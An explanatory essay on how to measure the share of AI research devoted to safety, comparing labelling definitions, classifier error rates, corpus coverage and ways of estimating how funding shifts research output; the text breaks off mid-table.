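# Measuring how much AI research goes to safety: labelling papers and patents, and using the labels to estimate the effect of funding and policy

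## What a safety label is needed for

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues something its developers never intended. Universities, AI companies and government institutes do the work, and charities, governments and firms pay for much of it. A much larger body of work, called capability research, mainly makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. The safety share is the fraction of a stated body of AI research that counts as safety research under a stated definition. To compute it, someone has to label every paper or patent in that body as safety research or not, by hand or with a program.

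In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing resources to Britain over five years for AI safety and security research, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. The British government also promised another £120 million to its AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, according to UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats*. Funders will want to know whether spending more on AI safety leads to more safety research, and how much more. Spending figures alone can't show this. Around 2017 several leading researchers left non-profits and universities for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* notes that spending rose significantly while the effect on output may have been smaller. Largely the same people were doing the work at a higher cost. Funders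 therefore need to compare the amount of safety research before and after the money arrived, and they can't count it until the papers have been labelled.

### How far research moves

Economists express the answer as an innovation elasticity: the percentage change in research output of one kind for a one per cent change in its funding, its price or some other incentive. Suppose safety funding goes up by 50 per cent and the yearly count of safety papers then goes from 100 to 120. The elasticity is the logarithm of the growth in papers divided by the logarithm of the growth in funding:

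ln 1.2 / ln 1.5 = 0.182 / 0.405 ≈ 0.45

Dividing the percentage changes, 20 by 50, gives 0.40, which is close to the 0.45 from logarithms, but the percentage result changes when the direction is reversed. If papers fall from 120 to 100 while funding falls by a third, percentages give 0.50, whereas logarithms still give 0.45. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), on AI systems that speed up AI research, uses the same ratio of log changes.

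An elasticity below one means output grows more slowly than funding. If 0.45 held at every scale, doubling the funding would yield about 37 per cent more papers, and doubling the papers would take about 4.7 times the funding. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI company should divide its computing power. In that model, with an elasticity of one half, halving capability research's share of that power would slow it to about 71 per cent of its previous pace.

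The elasticity of 0.45 measures the effect of the money only if the number of safety papers would otherwise have stayed the same, and in a growing field it probably would have risen. If the count would have reached 110 anyway, the money would account only for the rise from 110 to 120, and the elasticity would drop to about 0.21.

Funding has to be labelled too. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* adds up funding for research that reduces risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and deliberately leaves out fairness, privacy and disinformation. Dividing the growth of a paper count that includes fairness by the growth of that funding total therefore gives a number that means very little. Nvidia's gift of computing time is also hard to label. NVIDIA states that all of it will go to the safety and security of AI agents (systems that act on their own), but some will support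 a laboratory led by University College London that is exploring new AI architectures, and another led by Oxford that works on how AI systems learn. DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, had presented these two laboratories under the headline *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. The headline is weak evidence of what the laboratories will do with this computing time, but it would be rash to count the whole $50 million a year as safety input without checking how they use it.

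### Why the capability side needs counting too

Safety output can rise while its share of research falls. Suppose the field in the example began with 100 safety papers, 600 capability papers and 300 that were neither, such as applications of existing AI to crop yields. A year later it has 120, 780 and 360. The number of safety papers has risen by a fifth, but their share has fallen from 10 to 9.5 per cent, and there are now 6.5 capability papers for every safety paper, up from 6. The growth of safety research is therefore a poor measure of its balance with other research. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), estimates that safety research grew by 312 per cent between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research.

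Many funders of safety research care more about the balance between safety and capability research than about the total amount of safety research. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) defines the term as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that enhance safety, and traces it to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A funder with that aim needs two elasticities, one for safety papers and one for capability papers. In the example, if the extra money caused all the growth, the elasticity is 0.45 for safety papers and ln 1.3 / ln 1.5, or about 0.65, for capability papers, so the grant would have shifted the field toward capability research.

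There are reasonable arguments both that safety funding speeds up capability research and that it slows it down. Gan points out that when a company has a fixed stock of chips, the computing power it uses for safety can't be used to advance the frontier, so more safety research should mean less capability research. But *Safety and General Capabilities*, a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Book, warns that safety research may unintentionally speed up capabilities, and donated computing power, such as Nvidia's, need not be taken from capability research. Theory doesn't settle the direction of the effect, so estimating it requires counting safety and capability research.

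Research on energy offers a precedent. The economist John Hicks proposed that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. *Economic Conditions for Innovation* (2020) recounts a 1999 finding that energy prices left the overall rate of innovation unchanged but altered its direction for several of the products tested. A count of energy-saving inventions alone could not have distinguished this change in direction from a general increase in innovation.

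### Measuring the errors in a label

No labelling method gets every paper right. Take 1,000 AI papers, of which 50 really are safety papers by the definition in use, as careful readers would judge them. A classifier (a program that assigns labels) goes through the same 1,000 with this result:

| | Really safety | Really something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled safety | 40 | 38 | 78 |
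| Not labelled safety | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the fraction of papers in the set that are safety papers, here 50 of 1,000, or 5 per cent. Recall is the fraction of those safety papers that the classifier finds, here 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. Precision is the fraction of papers labelled safety that really are safety papers, here 40 of 78, or 51 per cent. The false positive rate is the fraction of non-safety papers that the classifier wrongly labels safety, here 38 of 950, or 4 per cent.

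Nearly half of the papers labelled as safety do not belong in the category, even though the false positive rate is only 4 per cent. Papers outside the category outnumber those inside it by 19 to 1, so mislabelling a small share of them produces almost as many false positives as true ones. If the base rate were 2 per cent, the same classifier, with recall and false positive rate unchanged, would find 16 of the 20 real safety papers in every 1,000 and add about 39 false ones, reducing precision to 29 per cent. Precision measured on one collection of papers is therefore a poor guide to precision on another where safety papers are rarer or more common.

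Raw agreement overstates a labeller's skill for the same reason. The classifier and the careful readers agree on 952 papers out of 1,000, but a program that never applied the safety label would agree with the readers on 950. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If the readers applied the safety label at random to 5 per cent of papers and the classifier to 7.8 per cent, both would apply it to 0.4 per cent of papers and both would withhold it from 87.6 per cent, so they would agree 88 per cent of the time by chance. Kappa divides the agreement above that level by the maximum possible agreement above it, which gives (95.2 − 88.0) / (100 − 88.0), or 0.60. Perfect agreement scores 1, and the program that never applies the safety label scores 0. Researchers also compute kappa between two human labellers, without treating either as correct. A low value there often means that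 the definition is unclear, which a better classifier would not fix.

### What each use asks of the label

People want labelled counts for three purposes, and a label that serves one of them can fail another.

The simplest use of a safety label is to describe the field at one date. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates the share of AI companies' research that goes to safety, as a step towards arguing about what the share should be. Newspapers and policymakers use such numbers too. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) used an earlier Georgetown estimate to question public and private priorities. Several proposals also specify a share for safety. Gan lists OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligent systems, and a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues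 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, floats a legal minimum of, for example, 25 per cent of a company's computing power.

To measure the level of safety research, the total has to be right, and individual papers matter less. The classifier in the table reports a safety share of 7.8 per cent when the true share is 5 per cent, because it wrongly labels 38 papers as safety and misses only 10 real ones. If it had wrongly labelled only 10, the share would have been exact, though one in five of the papers labelled safety would still have been wrong. Those labels would be good enough for a report on the state of the field, but not for a reading list.

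A classifier that always finds 80 per cent of safety papers, and adds no false ones, shows the correct growth rate. False positives distort the trend even when the classifier's error rates stay constant. Suppose the true share rises from 2 to 5 per cent, a factor of 2.5. The classifier in the table would show a rise from 5.5 to 7.8 per cent, a factor of only 1.4, because false positives add almost the same amount to both figures. Error rates also seldom stay constant for years, since authors change their vocabulary. If recall rose gradually from 60 to 80 per cent because more authors began using the words a classifier looks for, the count would grow by a third with no change in the research.

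Estimating a causal effect also requires that the labelling errors not respond to the funding or policy under study, which is a harder condition to meet. They easily might respond, because a grant programme for safety gives researchers a reason to relabel their work, which means describing unchanged research in new words so that it counts as the favoured kind. If 15 of the 20 extra papers in the first example were old lines of work with a new abstract, the real growth was from 100 to 105 papers, and the elasticity is about 0.12, not the 0.45 estimated from the labels.

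The causal use also needs a comparison that isolates the effect of the money, and biomedical research offers a good example. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists respond when the US National Institutes of Health offers grants on a set topic. The comparison, described in Myers (2019), *Scientist led or mission oriented*, matched scientists whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the grant's topic. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a count in the second year would have shown an effect, while one in the sixth would have shown little or none. Myers also estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change a project's direction by 30 per cent, whereas the agency typically set aside $2–3 million for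 a whole targeted competition. It is unknown whether AI researchers would need as much. They may well need less, since Myers attributes part of the cost to biomedical scientists' long specialised training.

Even this design needs something like a label, because Myers had to measure how close each paper came to the grant's aims. For NIH grants, at least, the agency had written those aims down.

### No official category

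Researchers on clean energy have an advantage because patent offices attach an official tag to climate technologies. *Exploratory Modelling of Multi-System Transformation Pathways from Real-World Data* (2026) describes counts of environment-related patents as a widely used proxy for the direction of technological effort. Economists have used patent classes to estimate how much fuel prices move carmakers from combustion engines towards electric ones. The categories may be imperfect, but the offices that assign them have no stake in the research results, and different research teams can use the same categories.

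ETO notes that AI safety has no single authoritative definition, and chose a very broad one. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had a language model sort conference papers and calls the definitions given to the model the main design decision. Those definitions separate safety from ethics, reliability and general machine learning. The two schemes classify some ordinary papers differently. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists gender bias among the themes of safety research, while Silva's scheme puts a paper on discrimination under ethics.

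A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and thinks a regulator would find the two very hard to separate, partly because companies know much more about their own work. It would prefer to make companies publish, with limited exceptions, whatever they produce with the computing power reserved for safety, so that their competitors would also get any capability gains. This might make a minimum for safety enforceable without separating safety from capability work, but a funder would still not know how much of the published work was safety research.

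## Writing the definition of safety research

There is no official category for AI safety research, so anyone who measures its share of AI research has to define it. One sentence is rarely enough, because whether a difficult paper counts depends on what the words in the definition mean. Researchers therefore write a codebook, which adds notes on each term, lists of topics that do and don't count, and rules for awkward cases. Published labelling schemes differ on which AI systems and harms they cover, how central safety must be to a paper, and whether a paper can belong to two categories.

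### Georgetown's codebook

ETO defines AI safety research as research focused on getting AI systems to do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". It refers to real-world conditions because a system that scores well in the laboratory can still fail in use, where the data may differ from its training data and people may feed it malicious inputs.

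The words "focused on" exclude the most research. Safety has to be the main subject, so an unrelated paper that ends with a short impact assessment doesn't qualify. The link to safe use also has to be direct. A new variant of gradient descent, the procedure used to train most AI models, may make systems more accurate and so less likely to fail, but ETO would probably exclude it. ETO would probably also exclude an argument that developers should prefer utilitarian ethics to an ethics of duty, but would probably include a method for keeping an AI system to utilitarian values.

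Papers seldom state a system's "intended function", so the people labelling them have to infer it. ETO tells them to assume that nobody intends what a reasonable outsider would condemn. For example, they assume that a carmaker doesn't intend its cars to kill people and that a lender doesn't intend its scoring algorithm to discriminate illegally. Discrimination therefore counts as a safety problem, because a biased credit score is a failure to work as intended. The assumption helps less when the disputed harm is the system's purpose. Reasonable outsiders disagree about police surveillance, for instance, so two labellers could disagree about whether a paper proposing limits on police use of facial recognition is safety research.

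"Side effects" covers only what follows directly from a deployed system's actions, so a paper on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise some governments doesn't count.

The codebook then lists topics. It includes:

- robustness, meaning reliable performance on noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately altered inputs
- explainability
- alignment with human values and intentions, and specifying goals that capture what designers want
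- unwanted bias in systems or their data
- monitoring, control and testing of systems in use
- training for users and developers, and other measures around a system that affect its safety

It ordinarily excludes:

- most research on privacy-preserving machine learning
- theoretical argument about what fairness or ethics should mean
- research agendas, and studies of AI research itself
- AI that addresses safety or fairness problems in other domains, such as crime prevention

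ETO describes papers that stress benchmark gains and research on public policy as "less likely" to qualify, which doesn't tell a labeller whether to include a given paper. The policy rule is also hard to reconcile with the list of included topics, which mentions interventions related to AI governance. A paper on how companies should report AI accidents could be included or excluded.

ETO's rule excludes research agendas, so the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would ordinarily not count as safety research. Yet Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit it with defining the field's technical agenda, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used it as one of 11 influential papers from which to search for others. Excluding agendas is defensible in a measure of yearly output, since an agenda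 is a plan for research and not a result, but leaving this paper out of a history of the field would be strange.

### Which systems and which harms

Silva uses a much narrower definition, which covers research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable AI systems. The dangers it names are misalignment (a system pursuing goals its developers did not want), misuse, loss of control, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and catastrophe more generally. Silva adopted this scope because AI companies use much the same one in the frameworks that set out when they must add safeguards, even though the paper argues that leaving racial harm out of safety is wrong.

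Each paper goes into only one of Silva's four classes. The reliability and explanation class covers work on robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or already deployed models, so that ordinary gains in reliability don't count as safety. Other rules split topics that ETO treats as one. For example, work on adversarial robustness (the ability to withstand inputs deliberately altered to cause a mistake) counts as reliability for narrow vision models and as safety for large language models or agents.

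This rule makes trends harder to measure. Suppose a research group studies the same kind of attack for five years, first against image classifiers and then against language models. Its early papers count as reliability research and its later ones as safety research, though its question hasn't changed. Some of the growth that Silva finds in safety research may come from such changes in label, because the field turned to language models in those years.

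*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) presents the AI Safety Research Tracker, which has nearly the same four classes: frontier safety and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The tracker's makers acknowledge that the border between frontier safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy, and they publish the classifier's reasoning for every paper. They also score each safety paper on a seven-point scale for how centrally it addresses safety, so a reader who finds their definition too broad could count only the more central papers.

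Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh interpret the term far more widely. For their 2025 review, they searched two databases for papers on AI or machine learning whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers by following citations. Many of the 2,783 results were irrelevant, and they kept 383. The most common risk in these papers was noise and outliers, which includes problems such as training a classifier on wrongly labelled examples. ETO lists noisy and corrupted inputs under robustness, so it would count many of these papers as safety research, while Silva would put most of them under reliability.

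### Subject, motive, words and venue

A definition also has to specify what evidence qualifies a paper as safety research. ETO uses the paper's subject. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also required the paper's stated motivation to include a clear need for safe AI, and excluded papers whose results apply only to one narrow domain. Silva's classifier labels safety as a paper's primary goal, a goal equal to its others, or a side note, and excludes papers in which it is a side note.

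If the labels will later be used to estimate the effect of funding, stated motive is riskier evidence than subject, because researchers can relabel their work by adding one sentence about safety, while changing what they study takes longer. But subject alone is also unreliable, since a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs may be the same whether the researchers want to prevent accidents or sell a better product.

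Roytburg and Miller compiled 114 safety keywords, including "reward hacking", "human feedback" and "validation", and 102 ethics keywords, including "gender bias", "copyright" and "transparency". If a paper contained at least one keyword, a language model then judged whether its main contribution was to safety or ethics. This second step was necessary because the keywords alone had a false positive rate of 41 per cent for safety in a small test. The model's prompt describes safety as the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved. Its list of topics also includes "scalability", which in most of machine learning is a capability concern.

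For their analysis, though, Roytburg and Miller went back to the keywords. They labelled a paper pure safety if all its matches came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. This lets a paper belong to both fields, but it also makes the label depend on small differences in wording. For example, "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper that uses the phrase "AI transparency" matches both lists and is labelled mixed.

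The simplest way to classify a paper is by where it appeared. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, counted the full proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, as AI ethics. Two people applying this rule will produce identical lists, but both will count some safety papers as ethics. Silva found 63 safety papers at AIES, FAccT and a third ethics conference. The method wasn't available for safety, which has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended their earlier review with papers from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers.

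The choice of definition affects which papers count as safety research. Silva compared how the two teams had classified the same papers. Of those that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, Silva also classified 81 per cent as ethics. Of the 1,882 they called safety, Silva classified only 27 per cent as safety, 31 per cent as reliability, 32 per cent as general machine learning and 10 per cent as ethics.

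### Five borderline papers

The table applies each scheme to five imaginary papers. The second repeats the first paper's experiment on a language model. The fourth works out how a small model, built only for study, arrives at its outputs. The fifth trains a model from human preferences by having people compare its answers and teaching it to give the kind they prefer. The verdicts assume that the authors present safety as a main reason for the work wherever they plausibly could. The verdicts for the Tracker are inferred from the names of its classes and subdomains.

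| Paper | ETO | Silva | Tracker | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness, image classifier | Safety | Reliability | Probably reliability | Safety | Safety |
| Adversarial robustness, language model | Safety | Safety | Probably safety | Safety | Safety |
| Social bias, language model | Safety | Ethics, unless studied mainly as a frontier-safety problem | Probably ethics | Ethics, or mixed if safety words also appear | Depends on the stated motive |
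| Interpretability, toy model | Probably safety | Safety | Probably safety | Safety | Safety |
| Training from human preferences | Probably safety | Safety | Probably safety | Safety | Safety |

ETO's definition is broad enough to include all five. The toy model is the least certain inclusion, because explainability is on ETO's list but a model that nobody will deploy has only a distant link to real-world use. Silva's rule for this case classifies interpretability work as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent or reason, even if it studies a toy model, and classifies explanations for the people a decision affects as ethics.

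The schemes' agreement that preference training is safety research is more surprising than their disagreement on bias, because this kind of work also makes a model easier to sell. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh file it under enforcing control over a system. Silva and the Tracker each have a subdomain for alignment training, and *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, lists it as a way to teach models objectives that match human ones. ETO's rule about benchmark gains might exclude a preference-training paper that mostly reports higher scores, and Silva's test would exclude one that mentions safety only in passing. If every scheme counts the technique as safety, a funder can't use their agreement to judge whether it also advances capability.

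### What "not safety" contains

Subtracting the safety papers from the total doesn't measure capability research, because the remainder includes other kinds of work. Silva's fourth class takes any paper without a safety, ethics or reliability focus, which covers work on performance and efficiency but also learning theory, scientific applications, linguistic analysis and datasets. The Tracker calls its fourth class "general capabilities", but every paper in its corpus has to go into one of four classes, so a proof about how fast an algorithm converges or a model that predicts rainfall would go there too.

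A yes-or-no scheme such as ETO's puts most privacy work, most AI policy research and every study that measures how much AI research goes to safety in the same "not safety" category as a paper on a new variant of gradient descent.

Counting this remainder as capability research can make funding appear to increase capability research when it doesn't. Suppose again that a field has 100 safety papers, 600 capability papers and 300 that are neither, and its funding grows by 50 per cent. This time capability research stays at 600 papers, while applications to farming and medicine grow from 300 to 480. The non-safety total rises by 20 per cent, from 900 to 1,080. Counting all of these papers as capability research gives an elasticity of about 0.45, when the true figure is zero.

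A usable definition of capability research would need its own codebook. Whether a paper is capability research depends on its main effect, but someone reading the abstract sees only what the paper claims. One workable rule would count a paper if its main claimed result is a higher score on a test of general ability, success at a task that AI systems could not do before, or the same performance with less computing power or data. ETO's example of a paper outside safety, on an architecture that requires less training data, would count.

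The codebook would also have to settle how general an improvement in capability must be to count. A better crop-yield model lets AI do slightly more, but hardly in the way that worries a funder of safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's test for safety papers, that the contribution should reach beyond one narrow application, would also work here. Datasets and theory need separate rules, since a new dataset may improve capability more than a new algorithm does.

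Most importantly, labellers should answer the capability question separately from the safety question. The two yes-or-no answers put each paper in one of four groups: safety only, capability only, both or neither. A paper on preference training could then count as both. In a scheme that allows one class per paper, it would count only as safety and be left out of the capability count.

### Whether fairness belongs under safety

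The argument over social bias is about funding as well as the meaning of "safety". Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", common among AI ethics researchers, that attention to unlikely but enormous future risks draws talent and funding away from harms that people, often from marginalised groups, already suffer. If funders pay for "safety", people who study those harms lose funding when the definition leaves out their work.

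Silva argues more specifically that company frameworks list the dangers that trigger action, and that most leave out racial discrimination, the exceptions being Nvidia's and Cohere's. In Silva's account, these triggers influence which tests researchers build, and the tests influence what gets funded and published. Safety measures themselves also cause some of the harm. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, work badly for racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. A faulty safety measure looks like a safety problem on almost any definition, but of 254 papers that focus on race, only three used safety vocabulary to describe the racial harm.

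Silva concedes that the scheme assigns most work on social bias to ethics, so the scarcity of race research among the safety papers is partly a result of the scheme itself. The vocabulary count is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how a paper is classified. But it shows only that authors keep the subjects apart, not that they are wrong to. Silva also draws on writers who trace the intellectual roots of the safety movement to eugenics. Whatever the merits of that history, it doesn't help a labeller decide which papers belong together today.

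Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for a broad definition on different grounds. They say that if the public identifies the field with human extinction, this may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and people who doubt the extinction scenarios may come to resist safety measures in general. They point to aviation and medicine, where safety has always included ordinary failures. This is a good argument for counting robustness research, but a weaker one for counting fairness research, because an aircraft can be safe even if its tickets are unfairly priced.

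The main argument on the other side is about severity. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that other problems stop mattering once everyone is dead, and Geoffrey Hinton as saying that replacement by more intelligent machines is a more serious threat than bias. One can accept this ranking and still count work on both harms as safety research, much as road safety covers both deaths and broken legs. But the ranking is a reason to count them separately, because a funder worried about extinction learns little from a total that may be mostly fairness research. ETO warns readers with longer-term concerns that its figures may describe different research from what they have in mind.

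Roytburg and Miller also describe a "scoping argument", that AI ethics recommendations are often too vague for engineers to build into a system. That may be true of calls for justice or inclusion, but many fairness papers propose exact mathematical criteria. Ethics also seems to be a clearer category for labelling than safety, since Silva's labels matched Roytburg and Miller's much better on ethics.

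The two fields are also less separate than the dispute between them suggests. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of co-author links join people in the same field, but that 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers were mixed when classified by keywords. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They recommend starting with these shared problems while stating the remaining disagreements openly.

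Researchers can avoid taking a side by labelling fairness, reliability and frontier safety separately and publishing the total with and without each. Silva intends to release labels that let readers add the reliability class to safety. This doesn't fully settle the dispute, because newspapers and ministries will still quote one number as "AI safety", and whoever chooses that number will decide which kinds of research it excludes.

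### A checklist for a definition two people can apply alike

1. **Say what the labeller reads.** A title and abstract will miss a safety experiment that appears only in the body of the paper, so both people must read the same parts.
2. **Name the AI systems.** "Highly capable" needs a test, such as a list of model types. If the test changes as models improve, relabel the older papers too.
3. **Name the harms, and how direct they must be.** Give one example just inside the line and one just outside, as ETO does with its two papers on utilitarian ethics.
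4. **Choose between subject and motive.** If a stated motive counts, record it separately, so that someone can later check whether motives changed when the money arrived.
5. **Set how central safety must be.** "At least equal to the paper's other goals" is clearer than "relevant to safety", but it still takes judgement, and Silva calls this the study's weakest label.
6. **Allow two labels, or rank them.** If each paper gets only one, write down which class wins when a paper fits both.
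7. **Fix the default for doubtful papers.** ETO tells labellers to leave out a paper whose subject is unclear. Silva's first pass keeps doubtful papers, and a second pass removes the weaker ones. In a set of 1,000 papers with 50 clear cases and 30 doubtful ones, the default alone decides whether the share is 5 or 8 per cent.
8. **Turn every "less likely" into a verdict.** State what evidence would let a policy paper or a benchmark paper in.
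9. **Define capability research in its own right,** with examples, and never as whatever is left over.
10. **Test the rules on two people.** Have them label the same papers separately, including the five in the table, and discuss only the disagreements. Rewrite the rule behind each one, then repeat the test on papers neither has seen. ETO's staff went through several such rounds before anyone trained a classifier.

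## Choosing which research to count

Two people who apply a definition alike will still report different safety shares if they apply it to different collections of papers. Every collection leaves out some safety papers and some other AI papers, and the effect on the share depends on how much safety research the missing work contains. Suppose a database holds a fraction w of all AI research, the safety share inside it is a, and the safety share of the missing work is b. The true share is then

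w × a + (1 − w) × b

If the database holds 80 per cent of the research and 2 per cent of that is about safety, the true share is 1.6 per cent if none of the missing research is about safety, and 3.6 per cent if a tenth of it is. Outsiders can't measure the safety share of research that a company or an army keeps private, but an analyst can try several values for it and publish the resulting range of estimates.

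### Four collections and their gaps

The table compares each collection with all AI research done anywhere. The directions are judgements, because most of the research missing from the collections is inaccessible.

| Collection | Main gaps | Likely error in the share |
|---|---|---|
| All scholarly articles | Forum posts, company web pages | Too low |
| | Unpublished company work, military research | Too high |
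| | Articles written only in Chinese | Unknown |
| Preprints on arXiv | Journal articles that never appeared as preprints, many of them applications | Too high |
| Main conference tracks | Workshop papers, forum posts | Too low |
| | Journal articles on applications | Too high |
| Company output | Research that the company keeps private | Probably too high |

ETO computes its safety share from the largest of these collections, Georgetown's Merged Academic Corpus. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the corpus contains over 280 million articles merged from The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. These include working papers and preprints as well as journal papers, and ETO believes the corpus covers the large majority of published research in English. But safety researchers also publish a good deal of work on forums and company websites, which scholarly databases seldom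 cover. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex and had to collect them from the company's website.

Coverage of Chinese-language research is poor because ETO, like many organisations outside China, has lost access to sources it once had. ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, its public dashboard of research trends, explains that the dashboard therefore leaves out every article without an English title or abstract. It still counts articles that Chinese researchers publish in English. Including the missing articles could raise or lower the safety share, depending on what Chinese-language journals publish, and ETO warns readers to treat its figures on China with particular care. The lost access also makes it unsafe to compare shares from early and later versions of the corpus.

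ETO cannot know how much military and commercial research stays hidden. Most military research presumably aims to make weapons, sensors and planning systems perform better, so including it would lower safety's share of the total. A broad definition of safety would still count some of it, because armies also test whether their systems fail under attack.

Preprints are easier to work with because arXiv, the server where most machine learning papers first appear, is free to search and holds the full text. But arXiv has less of the applied work found in medical and engineering journals, which raises safety's share of the total without any increase in safety research.

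Conference proceedings are smaller still, and reviewers have already selected the papers. A rise in safety's share may therefore mean that reviewers have become more favourable to safety papers, not that researchers are writing more of them. Main tracks also exclude workshops, where researchers often present new safety topics before their results are strong enough for the main conference. Estimates can differ even between similar collections. Silva found that safety made up 6.4 per cent of accepted papers in 2025, while *Brainrot* (2026), using a definition that includes information hazards, gives about 12 per cent for the same year at leading AI conferences.

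The choice of collection should depend on the question. A government that funds universities needs a collection that covers most academic publications, and a funder worried about the most advanced systems needs one that includes company research, even if the record is patchy. Anyone estimating the effect of a grant should also choose the collection before looking at the results, because one of the four may well show the hoped-for rise by chance.

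### How a program decides what counts as AI

There is no complete list of AI papers, so the denominator of the safety share is also an estimate. ETO bases it on arXiv's subject tags, such as "artificial intelligence" or "robotics", which authors choose when they upload a paper and arXiv's editors may correct. ETO trained a separate model for each of five subjects (AI, computer vision, language processing, robotics and cybersecurity) on the titles and abstracts of the tagged papers. It then ran the models on every other article in the corpus published since 2010 with an English title or abstract. Any article tagged as vision, language processing or robotics also gets the AI tag, even if the AI model didn't assign it.

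"All AI research" here therefore means research that resembles the papers arXiv's authors and editors label as AI. Those people mostly work in computer science, physics and mathematics, but the classifier is also used on articles from hospital and farming journals, whose authors write differently. The rule about robotics widens the total further, since a paper on the mechanics of a robot arm could be counted even if it involves no machine learning. About half the articles in ETO's whole corpus have no abstract in any language, so the models must classify some of them by title alone.

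Counting too many papers as AI research lowers the measured share that goes to safety. Suppose there are 100,000 genuine AI papers, of which 2,000 are about safety. If the classifier also counts 25,000 papers that only use standard AI tools, the share falls from 2 to 1.6 per cent, though the amount of safety research is the same. If such papers make up a growing proportion of the count as more doctors and engineers use AI, the measured share can fall even when safety's share of genuine AI research is steady.

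Errors in the AI classifier also affect the numerator, the count of safety articles. ETO counts an article as safety research only if both its AI classifier and a separate safety classifier accept it. The AI classifier may reject a paper on how pilots come to over-trust an automated system because it reads like psychology, and the paper would then be left out of the count however good the safety classifier is.

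Most checks of a safety share concentrate on the safety papers. It would also be worth asking readers whether a few hundred papers drawn at random from the denominator are AI research. Publishing the counts of safety papers and of all AI papers alongside the percentage takes little extra work and lets others substitute a denominator they trust more.

### Why the latest years mislead

Databases take time to collect new publications. ETO's rule of thumb, which it calls conservative, is that data for the most recent two years may be significantly incomplete. In late 2026, that makes any figure after 2024 uncertain.

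The gaps also distort the share of AI papers that are about safety, unless safety papers are added to the database as quickly as the rest. They may be added faster if more of them are preprints. Take a year with 100,000 AI papers. Half are preprints, of which 3 per cent are about safety, and half appear only in journals, of which 1 per cent are. The true share is 2 per cent. If the database has so far collected 90 per cent of the preprints and 60 per cent of the journal papers, it holds 1,650 safety papers out of 75,000, or 2.2 per cent. The number of safety papers is 17.5 per cent too low and the share is a tenth too high, so the same data could suggest a fall in safety research or a rise, depending on which measure is used.

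This makes it hard to judge a recent grant, because the papers it paid for fall in those years. The simplest solution is to wait. An analyst who saves a dated copy of the data each year can also compare counts made after the same delay, such as the count for 2025 as of the end of 2026 and the count for 2024 as of the end of 2025.

When sources give several years for one article, ETO uses the earliest, which for most conference papers is the year of the preprint. Strauss and colleagues generally kept the peer-reviewed version when they removed duplicates. The two rules can put the same paper in different years. This hardly matters for a five-year total, but it could change whether a paper is counted before or after a policy change.

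### Splitting papers among authors and weighting them by citations

ETO's Almanac counts a paper by two people in Texas and one in Tokyo as one paper for the United States and one for Japan, so its country totals add up to more than the world total. Strauss and colleagues instead split each paper by authorship, which would give Texas two thirds of this one and Tokyo one third.

Their study shows how much the choice can matter. They collected papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025 with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. The abstract lists 1,178 "safety and reliability" papers out of 9,439. The corresponding figures in an appendix are 438 and 3,140 for universities and 255 and 1,272 for companies, which seem impossible to reconcile with the abstract.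 Dividing 255 by 1,272 suggests that a fifth of company papers are about safety.

That division is wrong, because the row labelled "all generative AI" in fact leaves out the safety papers. Adding them back reproduces the total in the abstract exactly, and the author-split totals of 3,578 and 1,527 that the study uses elsewhere:

| | Safety and reliability | Other generative AI | Total | Safety share |
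|---|---|---|---|---|
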